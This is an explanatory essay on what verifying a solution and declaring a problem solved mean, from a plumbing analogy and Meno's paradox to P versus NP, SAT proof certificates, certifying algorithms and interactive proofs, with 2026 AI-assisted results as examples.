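# Verifying a solution and declaring a problem solved

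## What do "solved", "verified" and "declared solved" mean?

To verify a solution is to test whether it meets the conditions of its problem, and to declare a problem solved is to treat it publicly as closed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Within a day several programs had confirmed every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two weeks later the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, welcomed the news, but its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) still placed "the required state of rigorous human understanding" in the future. "Solved" has several meanings, and whether the problem is solved depends on which one is used.

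### Three states

Suppose a plumber repairs a leaking pipe by fitting a new washer and tightening the joint, but hasn't yet turned the water back on. Whether the joint will hold depends on the washer and the thread, whatever anyone believes. If it will hold, the problem is already *solved in fact*. When the plumber turns the water on, runs a dry tissue round the joint and sees that it stays dry, she *knows* that the problem is solved. Later the landlord marks the repair as done. That is a *declaration*, and the landlord is the *judge*, the person whose word closes the matter. In other settings the judge is a referee, a prize committee or a regulator.

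Only one of these states guarantees another. If the plumber knows that the leak is fixed, then it is fixed, though she can feel sure and be wrong. This rules out two of the eight possible combinations of the three states, and the other six can all occur. For example, the landlord can close the repair on the plumber's word while the joint still drips. He can also close it when the joint is sound but untested, in which case he is right by luck. Or the plumber can know that the joint holds while the landlord refuses to believe her and leaves the repair open.

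One person can also know that a problem is solved while another does not. Erdős Problems, a website that tracks the questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, includes a disclaimer that the label "open" reflects the site owner's current belief and that there may be literature the owner has not seen. If an unseen paper contains a solution, the problem is solved and the paper's author knew it, but the site still lists the problem as open.

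### What a problem asks for

The meaning of "solved in fact" is only as clear as the problem. In *How to solve it* (2020, first published in 1945), Polya tells the solver to begin by asking for the data, the unknown and the condition that connects them. Computer scientists write the problem as a condition R(x, y), where x is the data and y is a candidate solution. The condition holds exactly when y is a solution for x. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, calls R a "checking relation". The corresponding search problem is to find a y that satisfies R(x, y) for a given x, or to establish that there is none.

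In one of Cook's examples, R(a, b) holds when b divides a and is greater than 1 and smaller than a. If a = 91, the candidate 7 succeeds because 7 × 13 = 91, while 9 fails because dividing 91 by 9 leaves a remainder of 1. For someone who wants a factor of 91, 7 is the answer. For someone who only wants to know whether 91 is composite (that is, has such a factor), the answer is "yes", and 7 is a *certificate*, extra data that lets another person confirm the answer quickly without repeating the search. Cook also requires that a computer can evaluate R quickly, because his subject is speed. The bare form doesn't require this, so R(x, y) may hold even if nobody has a procedure for finding out whether it does.

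In *Scientific Problems and Constraints*, Nickles (2022) asks how far a scientific problem can be identified with the constraints on its solution, using the blackbody radiation problem of 1859–1900 as his case. The problem of finding the factors of 91 seems to be nothing more than its condition. This is less clear for one of Polya's puzzles, in which the solver must rearrange the letters of DRY OXTAIL IN REAR into a single word. The condition is that the word has those fifteen letters and is "probably a not too unusual English word". "Extraordinarily" has the right letters and nobody would dispute that it is common enough, but "not too unusual" can't be checked by counting. The leak raises a similar difficulty. If the joint lets through one drop a month, the plumber and the tenant may agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether it leaks, because they disagree about R.

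### One thing that works, or every case

The anagram is an *existence problem*, which is solved by finding one thing that works. Only that one thing has to be checked, in this case by crossing off fifteen letters and perhaps opening a dictionary. Solving a *universal problem* means showing that something holds in every case, and there may be far too many cases to inspect, or infinitely many.

One of Polya's puzzles starts as an existence problem and turns into a universal one. The task is to find whole numbers that add up to 100 and together use each of the ten digits exactly once. The attempt 19 + 28 + 30 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 uses every digit once but comes to 99. Changing the 30 to 31 brings the sum to 100, but then the 1 occurs twice and the 0 is missing. Each attempt takes seconds to reject. After a while one suspects that no attempt will succeed. This is a claim about all possible attempts,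 so a hundred more failures would strengthen the suspicion but not prove it.

The proof deals with every arrangement together. No number in the list can have three digits, since it would already be more than 100. So each digit stands either in a tens place or in a units place. The ten digits add up to 45. Let t be the sum of the digits in tens places; the digits in units places then add up to 45 − t, and the whole sum is

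10t + (45 − t) = 9t + 45 = 9(t + 5).

That is a multiple of 9 for every arrangement, but 100 is not. Someone who checks this proof looks at whether each line follows from the ones before and whether the argument covers every arrangement, without trying any arrangements herself. She would find a gap, for example, if the proof did not cover three-digit numbers.

Universal problems can still be put in the form R(x, y). Let x be the statement, let y be a proposed proof, and let R(x, y) hold when y is a valid proof of x. The task is then to find a single proof. Cook notes that a computer can easily recognise a *formal proof*, one written in a formal language so that software can check every step. A machine could check the Riemann hypothesis this way, by going through a proof instead of the infinitely many numbers the hypothesis covers. Concluding from a checked proof that a statement holds in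 every case requires the extra assumption that the rules of proof never lead from truth to falsehood.

Many problems need both sorts of check. *Problems*, a chapter of a University of Dundee course text, includes the problem of finding all integers n for which n(n + 1) is a perfect square. The answer is 0 and −1. Both work, since each gives 0, which is a square, but a marker who tests only these two numbers has not checked that the list is complete. No other integer works, because for positive n the product n(n + 1) lies strictly between the consecutive squares n² and (n + 1)², and the integers below −1 give the same products.

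A single counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim, but refuting an existence claim means showing that every candidate fails. A public database of Erdős's problems records this difference in its statuses. *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* (Huschenbeth, 2026) goes through statuses that include "verifiable" and "falsifiable" as well as plain "open". A conjecture is verifiable if a single finite example could prove it, and falsifiable if a finite counterexample could disprove it.

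### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition A is *necessary* for B if B never holds without A, and *sufficient* for B if A never holds without B. *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions* (Swartz, 1997) gives the example that air is necessary for human life. Air is not sufficient, since people also need water. Being divisible by 4 is sufficient for being even but not necessary, since 6 is even and not divisible by 4. Being born within the sound of Bow Bells is both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney, under the traditional definition cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*. Fitting a new washer is neither necessary nor sufficient to stop a joint leaking, because tightening the old one might have worked and the new one might be faulty.

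The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns that the two terms are systematically ambiguous. Here, the trouble is that "necessary" can mean either that B could not be true without A or that a rule forbids B without A. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) allow an award "if and only if" four conditions hold: a suitable refereed outlet, or another that the institute approves, has published the solution; at least two years have passed since publication; mathematicians generally accept the solution; and it satisfactorily answers the questions in the official description of the problem. The two-year wait is necessary for the prize because the institute's rules require it, but it does not affect whether the proof is correct.

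A solution that meets all four conditions is eligible for the prize, but the institute can still refuse to award it. Despite the phrase "if and only if", under the rule the institute only *may* award the prize when the conditions hold. Correctness is not itself one of the conditions. The institute decides "in its sole discretion" whether a solution has won acceptance and whether it answers the question, so the rules require the institute's judgement. It is hard to see how they could do otherwise, since a committee can only act on what it believes.

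### Is verification necessary for what?

People who ask whether a solution needs verifying may have any of several questions in mind, and the leak is enough to separate them.

Whether an actual test is necessary depends first on whether we mean that a problem is solved, known to be solved, or declared solved. Turning on the tap does not seal the joint, so at least for the leak, a test seems unnecessary for the problem to be solved. It seems much more relevant to knowing that the leak is fixed. Landlords can and do close repairs without testing them, so a declaration can be made without a test. Whether the declaration is justified without one is a separate question, and usually the one people are arguing about.

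Requirements for verification also differ in who must do the checking. The plumber may have tested the joint when the landlord has not, and he may or may not be entitled to rely on her report. A moisture sensor could test the joint with nobody in the room. The requirement might be "somebody must check", "the judge must check" or "a human being must check". A machine-checked proof that no person has read fails the third requirement, but it can meet the first if "somebody" can include a machine.

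Finally, a requirement might be that someone *has* checked the solution or only that someone *could*. A pipe joint behind a removable panel can be checked even if nobody ever does so, while one set in concrete can't be, even if it doesn't leak. Someone who thinks a problem can be solved without anyone checking the solution might still hold that a problem with no possible check is not a proper problem.

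### Errors, and what a check is a check of

Whether verification is sufficient depends on how the check can go wrong. A judge commits a *false acceptance* by declaring a wrong candidate correct, and a *false rejection* by refusing a correct one or keeping it waiting. One claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis was falsely accepted, if the mathematicians who commented on it were right. Fabricius (2021), in *Kumar Eswaran's proof of RH*, told a forum of Lean users that an expert committee in India had found Eswaran's proof correct after an open review lasting about a year. Patrick Massot answered that there was nothing to check, because the error had been well known for years.

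A stricter judge is less likely to endorse a wrong solution but more likely to reject a correct one. The institute's two-year wait gives mathematicians time to find a mistake, but it also delays the acceptance of every correct solution by at least two years. The rules let the institute reconsider a refusal after a further two years if new information comes to light, but they contain no procedure for taking back a prize. Because only a mistaken refusal can be reversed, it makes sense to lean towards delay.

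A check can also test either a single answer or the method that produces answers. Multiplying 7 by 13 *checks the instance*, and it works just as well if the 7 came from a guess. A proof that a factoring program returns a true factor whenever one exists *checks the method*. If f is the method, checking the instance means checking that R(x, f(x)) holds for a single x, while checking the method means checking that it holds for every x that has a solution. Checking a method is therefore a universal problem, even when each question the method answers is an existence problem.

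Lean is a *proof assistant*, software in which people write formal proofs and have them checked. Its *kernel* is the small part that accepts or rejects each step. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how the Lean community long guarded against a faulty kernel by running the same proof through several independent checkers, hoping that a bug in one would be absent from the others. This tests only that one proof, however many checkers are used. In 2026 AI models became good at finding such bugs, and Breitner built con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming set theory is sound. This result applies to any proof con-leche checks, including those not yet written.

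Even after a method has been checked, a particular use of it sometimes needs checking too. For example, a manufacturer may have shown that its washers withstand ten times the pressure in a kitchen pipe when fitted as the leaflet directs. A plumber who fits one still has to turn on the water to find out whether it went in straight.

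## Must a problem come with a test for its solutions?

The plumber knew before she started that a dry tissue would mean success. People also start on problems without knowing how they would recognise a solution, and there is an old argument that this makes no sense. In Plato's *Meno* (Lamb's 1924 translation), Socrates and Meno have failed to say what virtue is, and Socrates offers to keep looking. Meno asks how he can look for a thing when he knows nothing of its nature, and, if he did happen to find it, "how will you know it is the thing you did not know?"

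Socrates turns this into a dilemma. A man can't inquire into what he knows, since he has no need to, or into what he doesn't know, since he has no idea what to inquire about. This version leaves out Meno's last question, which is the one about verification. The teaching notes *Meno's Paradox* include that question and give an example: someone with no idea what a chiliagon is can't tell whether it has 1,000 angles or 1,001.

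Plato's own reply is that learning is recollection. The soul once had the knowledge, so it can guide the search and recognise the answer. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare object that if the soul acquired its knowledge by an earlier inquiry, the paradox applies to that inquiry too. The soul may always have had the knowledge, but there is a simpler answer to the paradox.

### Having a test without the answer

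To support the theory of recollection, Socrates asks a boy who has never studied geometry how long the side of a square must be to have twice the area of a two-foot by two-foot square. The boy first doubles the side to four feet, but that gives an area of sixteen square feet instead of eight. He then tries three feet and gets nine. When he admits that he doesn't know, Plato has Socrates count this as progress, because the boy no longer thinks he knows. Socrates then puts four of the original squares together to make a square of sixteen square feet and draws a diagonal across each, so that the four inner halves form a square of eight. The boy could never have found the diagonal's length by trying whole numbers or fractions, because √8 is irrational, but once the diagonals are drawn he can check the area by counting the halves. He was able to test a proposed answer from the start, even though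 he didn't know the correct one.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that the paradox needed a deeper reply. In *The Tacit Dimension* (passage reproduced on the web page *more Meno*), he argued that if people could state everything they know, they could never look for the solution to a problem. Since people do look for solutions and find them, he concluded, they must know things that they can't put into words. Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, replied that the paradox can be resolved without such tacit knowledge.

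Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence and of the psychology of problem solving, sided with Bradie in a short 1976 note. As Simon recounted it, Bradie's counterexample was a mathematician who hopes to refute Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. She doesn't have the number she is looking for, and there may be none, but she can test any candidate by subtracting each smaller prime and checking whether the result is prime. For 28, subtracting 3 leaves 25, which isn't prime, but subtracting 5 leaves 23, which is, so 28 is not a counterexample. Simon argued more generally that to know what you are looking for, you need a procedure for testing candidates, not one for finding them. The dilemma fails to distinguish knowing what condition a solution must meet from knowing which thing meets it.

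In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956), the computer scientist John McCarthy called a problem *well-defined* if there is a test for proposed solutions. He recalled in his *Commentary on "The inversion ..."* (1982) that he had written the paper in 1952 to clarify the meaning of "problem". The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps, but it may either reject a wrong one or run for ever. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which McCarthy and three colleagues wrote in 1955, has a stricter version, in which a mechanical test must settle whether a proposed answer is valid.

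McCarthy assumed that a Turing machine could carry out any test. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by fixed rules. Let f(n) be the machine's output for candidate n. Solving the problem means finding an n for which f(n) equals a required value r, such as 1 for "correct". The solver therefore has to work backwards from r to n, which is the "inversion" in the title.

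Trying the candidates in order won't do, because the machine might run for ever on candidate 1 and never reach candidate 2. The remedy is to limit the steps. Give candidate 1 one step, then candidates 1 and 2 two steps each, then candidates 1, 2 and 3 three steps each, and so on. Every candidate eventually gets as many steps as it needs, so this search finds a solution whenever there is one. McCarthy compared its efficiency to looking for a proof by going through all possible English essays. If there is no solution, the search never ends, and no machine can determine in every case whether there is one. So a problem can have a perfectly good test and still offer no point at which to give up. (The definition also sets no limit on how long the test itself may take. Adding one leads to the complexity class NP.)

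### Tests that can only reject

McCarthy's test has to confirm a right candidate, but it may fail to reject a wrong one. For some other problems, a test can reject wrong candidates but can't confirm a right one. Consider a sequence that starts from a whole number, where each even number is halved and each odd number is tripled and increased by 1 to give the next. The problem is to find a starting number from which the sequence grows without limit. The number 27 fails, because its sequence comes down to 1 after 111 steps. But if some number did have the property, the calculation would never end, and nobody could tell from the calculation alone whether the sequence would later come down.

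This question is as clear as asking for a factor of 91, even though calculation gives no test for it in McCarthy's sense. One could restore a test by asking for a starting number together with a formal proof that its sequence grows without limit, but that is a different problem, because a number could have the property without there being a proof of it. Anyone who wrote down such a number would have found a solution without knowing it, as Meno said Socrates would. So "no test, no problem" is plausible only if "test" means a clear condition rather than a procedure for applying it.

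Meno's own question, what virtue is, lacked even that, since there are no half-squares to count. In *Meno's Paradox in Context*, Ebrey (2014) argues that Meno's challenge is aimed at the explanatory definitions Socrates had been demanding, which Meno thinks nobody could propose or recognise. Still, Socrates had already rejected several answers without being able to say what would make one right. When Meno suggested that virtue is the ability to govern people, Socrates objected that this would not fit a child or a slave.

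In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) held that science has no firm rules for verifying or refuting a proposed solution. He pointed out that we can recognize a familiar face among a million, usually without being able to say how, and that medical students struggle for weeks before they can see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. These examples are more convincing than his argument from the *Meno*. They show that the test may depend on trained perception rather than written rules, but they don't show that people search without any test. Anyone without the training must then take the expert's word or wait for another kind of evidence.

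### Criteria that change during the work

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six marks of a well-structured problem. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, with a mechanical way of applying it. The others require, roughly, that the solver can represent the possible states, moves and relevant knowledge with a practical amount of computation. An *ill-structured* problem lacks at least one of these marks. Simon thought the boundary vague, and counted even chess as ill-structured in practice. "Best move" has an exact meaning, but no player can compute it, so a program maximises an approximate score, and the move with the highest score may still lose. McCarthy had similarly allowed that a worthwhile problem may not be well-defined, for instance when there are fairly satisfactory answers and no way to decide in reasonable time whether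 one of them can be improved.

Simon's account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship, taken from a 1923 article by Sir Oswyn Murray, is a good case for testing the claim "no test, no problem". The First Sea Lord and his assistant set out the speed, range, guns and armour in general terms. Constructors drew up provisional schemes, engineers placed the propellers and funnels, ordnance officers placed the guns and magazines, and so on through some fourteen departments. Late in the work, it usually became clear that the requirements overlapped and the ship could not have the best of everything. Round-table conferences agreed on compromises, and the design went to the Board for approval.

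Nobody could have written down at the outset the test that the final design would have to pass, but it would be odd to conclude that the Admiralty had no problem. A defender of the slogan can answer that it had a series of smaller problems, each with its own test. Simon half agrees, since he describes such work as well structured in the small and ill structured in the large. But the smaller tests don't add up to a test of the ship. As Simon points out, a finished design may violate requirements that it met at an earlier stage. Suppose the conference gives up two knots of speed to make room for armour. The design then fails the test of the first month and passes the test of the last, and the later test counts because the Board had the authority to change its mind. The Admiralty could do without a complete test in advance because it had a judge. (Whether the Board's final requirements captured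 what the navy needed is a matter of validation.)

### Wicked problems

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, described problems that also lack an agreed judge. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), they called these *wicked problems* and listed ten of their properties. Examples include where to build a freeway and how to deal with crime.

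Three of the ten are directly about verification. Solutions are good or bad, not true or false, and many parties are entitled to judge them, but none has the power to set the rules. There is no immediate or ultimate test of a solution, because a plan goes on having consequences indefinitely, and later harms may outweigh the benefits so far. There is also no stopping rule, so nothing in the problem itself shows the planner that the work is finished.

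Three more properties make checking harder. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, so there is no fixed specification to check a solution against. Every attempt has lasting effects; a city can't build a freeway to see how it works and then remove it without a trace. And each problem is essentially unique, so success with one is weak evidence that the same method will work on the next. The other four properties concern the open-ended range of possible solutions, the way each problem is a symptom of another, the choice among explanations, and the planner's responsibility for the results.

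According to Rittel and Webber, work on a wicked problem ends for reasons outside the problem. The planner runs out of time, money or patience, or decides that the result is good enough. Someone running McCarthy's search may also run out of time, but if the search finds a solution, the test confirms it and the work is finished.

Rittel and Webber's argument still allows some plans to be better than others. If a city builds a freeway to shorten journeys and journeys get longer, the plan has failed to achieve its aim, whatever else it achieves. A measurement can therefore count against a plan even when no measurement could establish that the city's traffic problem is solved.

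### A question made precise by its answer

Even in mathematics, one of the best-known questions had no exact formulation until it was answered. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would determine whether any given statement of first-order logic is valid, meaning true under every interpretation. If someone had produced one, mathematicians could have recognised it as a procedure and checked a proof that it worked. But proving that none exists requires a claim about all possible procedures, and in 1928 nobody had said exactly what a procedure was.

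In a 1936 paper, Alan Turing defined a procedure as something that the machines now named after him can carry out, and proved that none of them can settle every case of the decision problem. Alonzo Church reached the same answer that year from a different definition. A reader can check Turing's proof line by line, but it doesn't establish that his machines capture everything people had meant by a procedure. Turing argued for that separately, from what a person calculating with pencil and paper can do at each step. Church's definition also supported it, because it looks quite different but picks out the same functions.

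Before 1936, Hilbert and Ackermann's question seems to have come with a partial test, one that could confirm a "yes" but not a "no". Mathematicians had already found procedures for special classes of statements, and others could check them. If there had been only a vague topic until Turing made a problem of it, it would be hard to explain why his theorem answered the question rather than changing the subject.

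### Should the test come first?

The best reason to require a test in advance is that it stops judges from fitting the criteria to a candidate solution they have already seen. If the criteria were fitted to the candidate, meeting them would be no evidence that it solves the problem. When the test is already fixed, people who agree on little else can agree on whether a candidate passed.

However, a test written at the start depends on what people understand then, which is usually less than they will understand later. Suppose a mathematician in 1928 had insisted on defining "procedure" before going any further. An obvious choice would have been the primitive recursive functions, roughly those that a program can compute using only loops whose length is fixed before they begin. A proof that no such function decides validity would have passed the test without answering the question, because some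 procedures fall outside this class, as Ackermann himself showed that same year. With public plans, the danger is also political. If Rittel and Webber are right that how people describe a wicked problem largely determines what they will do about it, whoever writes the test makes much of the decision in advance.

It is therefore too much to require a complete test in advance for every problem. A weaker and more plausible requirement is that somebody can already rule out some candidates. The boy could rule out a side of four feet, Socrates could rule out the ability to govern, and the Sea Lords could have ruled out a ship with no guns. If nobody could rule out anything, there would be no reason to prefer one candidate to another, and it is hard to see what the problem would be.

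A judge could still bend the criteria along the way, so the reason for each change matters. A conference has learned something about the problem if it lowers the required speed by two knots because no ship can have both the original speed and the armour, but not if it does so only to accept a slow ship that the yard has already built.

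## When is checking an answer easier than finding it?

When a problem has a fixed test, applying the test can take far less work than finding something that passes it. Suppose someone wants to factor 8,633. The simplest method is trial division, which means dividing by 2, then 3, then 5, and so on through the primes. They can stop at the square root, which is just under 93, because two factors can't both be larger than that. Of the 24 primes in that range, the first 23 leave a remainder, and the last one, 89, gives 8,633 = 89 × 97. Checking this answer takes one multiplication.

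The gap widens quickly for larger numbers. In 1876 Édouard Lucas showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, by a method that doesn't produce a factor. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole presented the factors to the American Mathematical Society:

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

According to a much-repeated story, Cole worked out both sides on the blackboard without saying a word and sat down to applause. The multiplication takes 108 single-digit products and a long addition. To find the smaller factor by trial division, he would have had to test more than ten million primes. But every prime factor of this number is one more than a multiple of 134, which leaves about 1.4 million candidates. The work of finding an answer therefore depends on the method, and a better method may reduce it.

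A more recent example is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 and concerns maps built from polynomials. Such a map takes a point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, one can undo the map in a small region around any point, and the conjecture was that one can then undo it everywhere at once. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a map, found with the AI model Claude Fable, for which this fails:

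F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z ).

The points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody who has only the result can tell which point it came from. For the second point, the last coordinate is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and the other two take only a little longer. One also has to confirm that the determinant is −2 at every point, which is routine algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao called this an extremely quick verification. He also thought it highly unlikely that brute force would have located the map. For a map of this degree, as many as 1,329 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish, while a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Ramos, Hulak and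 de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the example with Isabelle, a proof assistant, in an entry dated the day of the announcement. (The conjecture is still open for maps of two variables.)

### P and NP

Computer scientists compare methods by how the number of steps grows as the input gets longer. For a number, the length is its number of digits, n. Trial division may have to test divisors up to about 10^(n/2), so two extra digits make the range ten times as long. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes n² single-digit products, so doubling the number of digits only quadruples the work. A method runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

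*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method settles in polynomial time. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. In terms of the condition R(x, y), a problem is in NP if a computer can evaluate R in polynomial time and there is a fixed k such that

the answer for x is "yes" exactly when some y of length at most |x|^k satisfies R(x, y),

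where |x| is the length of x. The limit on y is there because nobody can quickly check a certificate that is too long to read. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker who can solve the problem quickly can ignore the certificate. Whether every problem in NP is also in P is the P versus NP problem.

Both classes consist of yes-or-no questions, but a solver usually wants y itself. For many problems, a fast way to answer the question would also give a fast way to find y. In *satisfiability*, x is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and the question is whether some choice of values meets them all. If a program could always answer this quickly, a solver could use it to find the values one variable at a time. The solver would set the first variable to true and run the program to check whether the remaining variables can still work. If they can't, the solver would set the first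 variable to false, then repeat the process for each remaining variable. With fifty variables, this takes about fifty runs.

Satisfiability is also *NP-complete*, meaning that one can translate every problem in NP into it in polynomial time. So if P = NP, every problem in NP has a polynomial-time method for finding certificates. Cook points out that a practical method would let a computer find a formal proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. But a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is also polynomial, and nobody could run it even on a ten-digit input.

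If P ≠ NP, no method solves every case of satisfiability, or of any other NP-complete problem, in polynomial time, even though a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. This is weaker than the general claim that checking is easier than finding. Both would still be easy for many problems, such as finding the square root of a perfect square. There could also be a method that works quickly on most inputs and fails on a few, and Cook notes that such a method could bring most of the benefits of P = NP. Nor would P ≠ NP imply that a question about a single number, such as 8,633, is hard to answer, since a program can have the answer stored in it.

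A proof that P ≠ NP would also not settle how hard factoring is. Nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete, and Cook thinks it unlikely to be, so it could have a fast method even if P ≠ NP. Such a method would break RSA, a widely used form of encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that US security agencies said on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. Tangermann (2026) wrote that no company had publicly announced a way to break RSA, although the article's headline, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, goes further than its text. Factoring is still only conjectured to be hard, mainly because many people have tried and failed to find a fast method.

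P versus NP is still open, though most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson called it the "Final Boss" of the mathematics people have cared about in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), written on the day of the Riemann announcement. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for this problem too, discussed claims about the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equations in its December update, but none about P versus NP.

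### When the answer is that there is no solution

The definition of NP treats "yes" and "no" answers differently. When a list of conditions has a solution, the solution itself is a certificate for "yes". The obvious evidence for "no" is a list of every combination of values, each with a condition it breaks, and with fifty variables that list has about 10¹⁵ entries.

Some "no" answers do have short certificates. For example, 8,633 has no factor between 2 and 88. One can show this without trying any of those numbers, by giving the factorisation 89 × 97 and checking that both factors are prime. The only other factor greater than 1 is then 8,633 itself. Problems whose "no" answers always have short certificates that can be checked quickly form the class *coNP*. Deciding whether a number has a factor between 2 and a given limit is in both NP and coNP.

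Satisfiability is in NP, but most researchers doubt that it is in coNP. If it isn't, then NP ≠ coNP, and in any formal proof system some lists of conditions have no solution and no short proof that they have none. NP ≠ coNP would also imply P ≠ NP, because a fast method of solving a problem confirms "no" as easily as "yes". Nobody knows whether P ≠ NP implies NP ≠ coNP, so even a proof that P ≠ NP might not settle whether every list of conditions without a solution has a short proof that it has none.

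The *Boolean Pythagorean triples problem* shows how large the difference can be. The task is to colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. For example, 3, 4 and 5 can't all be red. Ronald Graham offered $100 for a solution. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825.

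For 7,824, the certificate is the colouring. A computer confirms in about a second that each of the 9,465 triples contains both colours.

For 7,825 the claim covers 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, a number with more than 2,300 digits. Heule and colleagues translated the problem into a satisfiability problem and divided it into a million cases by fixing the colours of some of the numbers. A program called a SAT solver then showed that each case was impossible, writing out a proof as it went. Each line of the proof adds or deletes a condition in a way that can't make a solvable list of conditions unsolvable, and the last line is a condition that nothing can meet. A separate program checked each line, so a reader need not trust the solver. The proof came to almost 200 terabytes.

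The full proof was too large to share, so Heule and colleagues published 68 gigabytes of data recording how they had divided up the cases. Anyone can use this data to rebuild the proof in about 13,000 processor-hours and then check it in about 16,000 more. The total of about 29,000 is not much less than the 35,000 or so that the original work took. If the full proof were available, checking it would take less than half as much processor time as the original work.

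A stricter check took even more computing time. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second run of the same problem with a formally verified checker. Solving the cases again took 508 processor-days, and the verified checker took 2,608, about five times as long. Even this check relies on a correct translation into a satisfiability problem.

There is a much shorter explanation of why 7,825 fails. In every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 share one colour, while 625 and 7,800 share the other. Since

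5,180² + 5,865² = 625² + 7,800² = 7,825²,

neither colour is available for 7,825. Anyone can check the sums in a few minutes, but the statement about every valid colouring is itself a universal claim, and Heule and colleagues needed a computer to establish it. They left open whether a proof that people could read exists. The length of their proof doesn't show that every proof must be long, and a single case can't settle whether NP = coNP, which is about how the shortest proofs grow as the problems get larger.

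### Answers that come with evidence

A SAT solver could have done all this work and printed only "impossible". Checking that answer would have required searching again, and rerunning the same program would have repeated any bug in it. The solver's proof allowed a better check, but someone had to design the solver to produce a proof.

In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) argue that programs should generally return, with each answer, a certificate that that particular answer is right. They call a program that does this a *certifying algorithm*. Their introductory example is checking whether a graph (a set of points, some joined by lines) is *bipartite*, meaning that one can colour the points with two colours so that every line joins points of different colours. Suppose a host has two tables and wants to separate every pair of guests who have quarrelled. The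 guests are the points and the quarrels are the lines.

The algorithm puts one guest at the first table, everyone who has quarrelled with her at the second, every unseated guest who has quarrelled with any of them at the first, and so on, recording which quarrel led to each placement. If the remaining guests have no quarrels with anyone seated so far, it starts again with one of them. If no quarrelling pair ends up at the same table, it returns the seating plan. Otherwise, it takes one such pair and follows the recorded quarrels back from each person until the two trails meet. The trails and the pair's own quarrel form a closed loop with an odd number of people.

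Such a loop shows that no seating plan can work. If Ann has quarrelled with Bob, Bob with Carol, Carol with Dan, Dan with Eve and Eve with Ann, the guests must alternate between tables around the loop, which puts Eve at Ann's table. To check the answer, the host only has to confirm that the five quarrels are real. He doesn't need to know how the program works, or that an odd loop exists whenever separation is impossible.

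Bipartiteness is in P, so the host could also have solved the problem himself. The certificate is useful here mostly because he doesn't have to trust a complicated program. If the program is correct, its output will always pass his check. If it has a bug, a certificate that passes still guarantees that particular answer. The remaining risk is that he rejects a right answer because the program produced a bad certificate for it. Whoever designs the algorithm has to find a suitable kind of certificate. McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, but they describe inventing suitable certificates as an art that is still developing.

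### Answers that respond to questions

When there is no convenient certificate, the supplier of an answer may still be able to convince a checker by answering questions. Suppose the supplier claims that two railway maps, each with fifty unnamed stations, show different networks, so that no matching of the stations makes all the connections agree. There are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible matchings, too many to check one by one.

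The checker can instead toss a coin to choose one of the maps, redraw it with the stations shuffled, and ask the supplier which map it came from. If the networks are different, a supplier with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same, the redrawn map doesn't reveal which one was chosen, so the supplier can only guess and is right half the time. After k rounds with fresh coin tosses, the probability that a false claim of difference has passed every round is 2^−k, which is less than one in a million for twenty rounds.

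This is an *interactive proof*. The checker never rejects a true claim if the supplier answers correctly, and she can make the chance of accepting a false one as small as she likes. The supplier must be present to answer and may need far more computing power than the checker. The checker must keep her coin tosses secret until the supplier answers. The supplier can't convince a third person with a record of the conversation, because that person can't know that the checker kept the tosses secret.

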